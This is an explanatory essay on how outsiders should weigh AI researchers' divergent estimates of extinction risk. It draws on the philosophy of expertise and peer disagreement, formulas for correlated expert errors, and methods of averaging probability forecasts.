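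Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as saying that technology companies often tell the public one thing and pay lobbyists to push for the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Such lobbying is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI wants strict regulation, but it is weak evidence against individual researchers, who don't control it.

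The computer scientist Cal Newport guesses, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, that many people at these companies share an ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He doesn't see money as the main motive, because he thinks the companies could stop building the riskiest AI agents without losing much revenue. The UCL survey fits part of this theory. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. But people could reach both views without sharing an ideology, just by expecting AI to become very powerful.

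An anonymous survey of everyone at these companies would help test the explanations. Anonymous estimates should be lower than public ones if the warnings are marketing, and higher if Coxon is right that senior staff sound calmer in the press than in private. Surveying new staff when they join and again a year later would help separate selection from what they learn or absorb from colleagues.

Marks's remark about senior staff fits several explanations. They may know more about unreleased models, but they may also have joined early because they were already worried. They also tend to own more shares, which gives them a stronger financial reason to either voice concern or keep quiet, depending on whether fear works as marketing.

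Selection alone could make a company's workforce unusually worried. Suppose 20% of AI researchers are worried about extinction, and worried researchers are four times as likely as others to join a company known for caution, such as Anthropic. Half of the company's researchers would then be worried, even though nobody had changed their mind or said anything untrue. Resignations like Coxon's have the opposite effect, because they leave a less worried group behind. Such departures may also partly explain why the longest-serving researchers in ESPAI were slightly less worried than the rest.

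## How much weight should an outsider give to these opinions?

A man who expects rain because his horoscope predicts it may still get wet. The origin of his belief doesn't show that it is false, but it does mean that nobody else should take an umbrella on his account. The same distinction applies to AI researchers who owe their estimates of long-run risk more to employers or friends than to evidence. The argument against relying on them has four steps:

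1. A researcher's estimate comes mainly from something other than evidence about the risk, such as an employer's interests or friends' opinions.
2. The researcher would therefore give much the same estimate whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. An estimate that would be much the same either way tells an outsider almost nothing about the danger.
4. So the outsider has almost no reason to adopt the estimate just because this researcher holds it.

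A reason to distrust a researcher's estimate doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, though people often conclude that it is. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), imagines someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while a person nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener has reason to believe the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. The descriptions may still be accurate, but the speaker's word is no longer a reason to believe them.

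An outsider who stops trusting a researcher's view of AI risk should return to whatever they believed before hearing it, rather than adopt the opposite view. This applies both to warnings that AI is dangerous and to reassurances such as LeCun's.

The argument that bias explains a researcher's opinion works equally well against either side, because none of its steps depends on whether the researcher's estimate of risk is high or low. Someone could cite LeCun's AI company or Yampolskiy's career as a source of bias. Anyone who uses the argument against only one camp has to show that bias explains that camp's opinions better than the other's. The evidence on employers, funding and background is too weak to show this for most researchers.

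A biased researcher's opinion is usually still some evidence. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes a weather forecaster who has plenty of data but is drunk. He would no longer defer to her completely, but he wouldn't ignore her either. Suppose an outsider who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% hears a warning from a biased researcher, who would give it 90% of the time if catastrophe were coming and 60% of the time if it weren't. The warning is 1.5 times as likely if catastrophe is coming, so the outsider should move to about 14%. A reassurance from someone equally biased in the other direction should lower the 10% to about 7%.

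In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts in general are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If so, that weakens the case for deferring to experts but gives outsiders no reason to prefer their own hunches, which are subject to those biases too.

### How can a layperson choose between experts?

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

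Outsiders find it hard to judge experts by their arguments because many of the premises are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning only experts can check them. For example, a layperson can't easily tell whether training will give an AI the wrong goals. But they can notice whether one expert keeps answering the other's objections while the other never responds, which is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show skill in debating.

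This test is more useful for deciding which individuals to ignore than for deciding which side of the AI dispute is right. One example is someone who says that people can always switch an AI off but doesn't address Russell's reply. Both sides include people who repeat an argument without addressing the standard reply. But in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics and the concerned participants could accurately summarise each other's best arguments, and each side had responses to them.

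Credentials do little to help an outsider choose among the field's top researchers, since LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared a Turing Award. Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning therefore shows that other researchers in the field approve of the holder's knowledge of it, but no comparable authority certifies people in long-run risk.

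If only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, Goldman would trust the other. In the AI dispute, both sides have money, careers or friendships at stake. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards people who have a political or financial stake in the technology they assess, but an outsider who ignored all such people would have few knowledgeable people left to ask. Goldman says laypeople have particular trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares, because the other experts have it too. For example, a field competing for funding might habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence.

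Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Most people today can't say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, laypeople can recognise the astronomer's expertise without understanding the calculations.

Predictions about AI's abilities can eventually be checked, and specialists did better than superforecasters on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. This is a reason to give specialists extra weight on what AI will be able to do, but not much of a reason to adopt their estimates of extinction risk, because accuracy in that tournament was almost unrelated to how worried forecasters were.

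### Should the experts move towards each other?

Philosophers also debate what experts themselves should do when they disagree. Kelly (2006) calls two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equals in intellectual virtues, such as intelligence and thoroughness, and in their exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher David Christensen, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to explain the debate. Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. One works out in his head that each owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should become much less confident in $43 and consider the two answers about equally likely.

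Elga defends a general version of this idea, the equal weight view, which says that people should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as their own. Otherwise, he argues, they could conclude that they were better judges than a peer merely by noting their disagreements and assuming the peer was usually wrong. Someone who wants to discount a peer's opinion needs a reason that doesn't depend on the disputed question. For instance, LeCun could discount Yampolskiy's opinion if Yampolskiy had a record of failed predictions, but not merely because Yampolskiy expects extinction.

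Critics object that the equal weight view would leave people with hardly any opinions on politics, philosophy or science, since intelligent people disagree about nearly everything interesting in these subjects. Elga denies that his view has this result.

Thomas Kelly rejects the equal weight view as a general rule, though he accepts its advice in some cases. If two spectators at a horse race see different horses win, Kelly thinks both should suspend judgement. But in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* (Kelly, 2010), he argues that the original evidence still counts after people discover that they disagree. A person who has evaluated plenty of evidence correctly may therefore be justified in changing their view less than a peer who has misjudged it. As the number of independent peers grows, their opinions can eventually matter much more than the original evidence.

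Experts who disagree about AI risk might deny that they are peers. Someone may consider a friend equally well informed about the climate, yet be so sure that humans are warming it that they would take any disagreement as a sign that the friend had made a mistake. Yampolskiy and LeCun could each say the same about the other, but neither would be giving a reason independent of their dispute.

It is also often unclear who is better placed to judge. The Encyclopedia suggests that people should respond to this uncertainty much as they would to disagreement with a peer. Similarly, if nobody can tell which of two people is heavier, it makes sense to treat them as equally heavy.

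On the equal weight view, the sceptics and concerned participants should have ended eight weeks of debate much closer together than 0.12% and 20%, unless they had independent reasons to distrust each other's judgement. Kelly's view allows whichever side judged the evidence correctly to move less, but the evidence about long-run risk is thin, so even that side should probably move somewhat. An outsider with no estimate to defend doesn't have to choose between these views. They should take both camps seriously unless they have an independent reason to favour one.

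### Why can a thousand opinions count as ten?

The remaining kind of evidence Goldman discusses is the number of experts who hold a view, which can be very misleading. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. An outsider who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more by hearing from a hundred followers. A follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. A scientist who does a separate experiment meets this condition, and so does one who listens to a colleague's reasons and looks hard for flaws before accepting them.

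If most people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction did so because they trusted Hinton and Bengio, their signatures add little evidence beyond the opinions of those two. Signatures from people who tested the arguments themselves add more. The same applies to researchers who dismiss the risk because LeCun does.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed how to measure the loss. Suppose that *n* experts are equally accurate on average, and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of an error, a measure of how widely it tends to spread, falls when an outsider averages the experts' answers. With independent experts, the variance of the average is 1/*n* of a single expert's. With correlated experts, it is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of a single expert's. The number of independent experts who would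 give the same precision is therefore:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the errors of 1,000 experts have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent experts is 1,000 / 100.9, or about ten. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
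|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The 0.39 in the last row comes from Cooke (2025), *Wisdom or Madness*. He analysed 40 panels of experts who had estimated quantities in their own fields, and whose estimates were later checked against the true values. For each estimate, he looked at where the true value fell within the expert's stated range of possibilities. These positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts on the same panel. Agreement among a panel's members did not predict how well the panel performed.

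Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, trace such correlations mainly to the information that experts rely on. If the available clues all support the same answer, people who use different clues will still reach similar answers. Experts also tend to have similar training and to read one another's work. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 between experts' forecasts in medicine, economics and sport, but these can't go directly into the formula, which requires the correlation between experts' errors. Competent forecasters' answers will be correlated simply because they all track the same outcomes.

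Nobody can measure how correlated AI researchers' errors about long-run risk are, because nobody knows the true answer. The correlation is unlikely to be zero, since most AI researchers learned similar methods and read similar papers. They also shared an error about mathematics, which AI mastered much sooner than they had collectively forecast. The errors of safety researchers who live and work together may be even more correlated.

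ESPAI's large sample is still useful for finding out what researchers think, but the formula shows a limit on how much their average answer can reveal about AI itself. By the same formula, a smaller group can deserve more weight. If 1,000 similarly trained researchers have errors that correlate at 0.2, they count as about 5 independent experts, while 40 equally accurate people from varied backgrounds, with a correlation of 0.05, count as nearly 14.

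An outsider who has already heard from many machine-learning researchers may learn more from an economist, a historian or a superforecaster than from another machine-learning researcher, even if that person is somewhat less accurate than the researcher.

### How should an outsider combine the estimates?

Suppose that five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5%, the mean is about 13%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.5%.

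To use this method, an outsider converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). An estimate of 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or 0.111, and 50% becomes 1. The outsider then multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root, which is about 0.036. Converted back to a probability, this is 0.036/1.036, or about 3.5%.

Changing a single estimate affects the three methods very differently:

| Estimates | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
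|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| The same, with 0.1% changed to 0.0001% | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| The same, with 50% changed to 99% | 5% | 23.0% | 8.2% |

The median is a good choice when some answers may be careless or badly mistaken, because one wild estimate can't move it far. But it ignores how extreme the other estimates are, even when an expert has a good reason for an extreme one.

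*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends using the mean of the experts' probabilities when an outsider trusts the experts but can't choose between them. If one engineer says a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in a billion, drivers should stay off it. The mean is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds is about 0.003%, which would make the bridge look fairly safe.

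Defenders of the geometric mean of odds argue that a well-calibrated expert who gives an extreme answer probably has strong evidence. Also, if new evidence should multiply every expert's odds by the same amount, an outsider gets the same result by combining the estimates before or after the experts take it into account. When Ville Satopää and colleagues tested methods in 2014 on 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median.

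That success may not carry over to AI risk. Satopää and colleagues found that they could improve the combined forecasts further by making them more extreme, which suggests that the forecasts had been too cautious. Most experts in calibration studies were overconfident instead, and if AI researchers are too, an estimate of 0.0001% may reflect that rather than strong evidence. The method also fails if anyone answers 0%, because the combined estimate is then 0% whatever the others think.

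The choice of average makes a large difference. For the adversarial collaboration's final medians of 0.12% and 20%, the mean is about 10% and the geometric mean of odds is about 1.7%. The mean seems more suitable here, because the two groups had rival pictures of how the world works and had already heard each other's evidence. But the 10% result depends heavily on giving both pictures equal weight. An outsider who thought the sceptics nine times as likely to be right would get about 2%.

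Cooke advises people who want better forecasts to look for better experts rather than bigger crowds, but for long-run risk there is no record of scored forecasts to identify those experts.

### What are the surveys for?

Katja Grace gives two reasons for asking AI researchers about long-run risk despite these problems. First, the surveys show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, she writes that people have often assumed nobody in the field is, which would give the public a strong reason to feel reassured if it were true. Second, governments can't avoid guessing about the future, because a decision to regulate a technology or to leave it alone depends on a guess. She would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than those of whoever happens to be in charge.

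Grace doesn't think the numbers are reliable. She points out that researchers' predictions vary so much that most individual predictions must be fairly inaccurate, however accurate the group's combined answer is. She thinks the right response is often to study the question urgently and more carefully rather than to act on the exact figures.

O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for such probabilities is itself a mistake. They argue that it hides researchers' uncertainty and excludes other ways of describing the risks. They prefer surveys that ask scientists to reflect on their own field, and cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They want policymakers and researchers to work together on harms that already concern the public instead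 of speculating about future ones.

The objection about uncertainty is a good one. A researcher who has studied the arguments for years and one who has no idea may both put the risk of extinction at 5%, and the survey will record the same opinion. AI Impacts could ask respondents how far they expect their estimates to move after a week's study, which would help tell the two apart. Leaving out the numbers would also hide differences, since one person who calls extinction "possible" may mean 0.01% and another 30%.

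The complaint about excluding other concerns is less convincing against ESPAI, which also asked about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rule, than against news reports that mention only the extinction figure. An outsider needs both kinds of survey to learn what worries researchers most and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Few objections to the surveys affect Grace's first use for them, because it depends only on what researchers believe. Many people in the field take the risk seriously, even if their errors are closely correlated and none of them can forecast. Using the figures as estimates of the danger is much harder to defend, though some decisions don't need a precise estimate. A government could reasonably pay for more safety research whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 5% or 13%. If it were deciding whether to give up most of AI's benefits to avoid the risk,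 the difference between those figures could matter a great deal, and it couldn't rely on surveys to choose between them.
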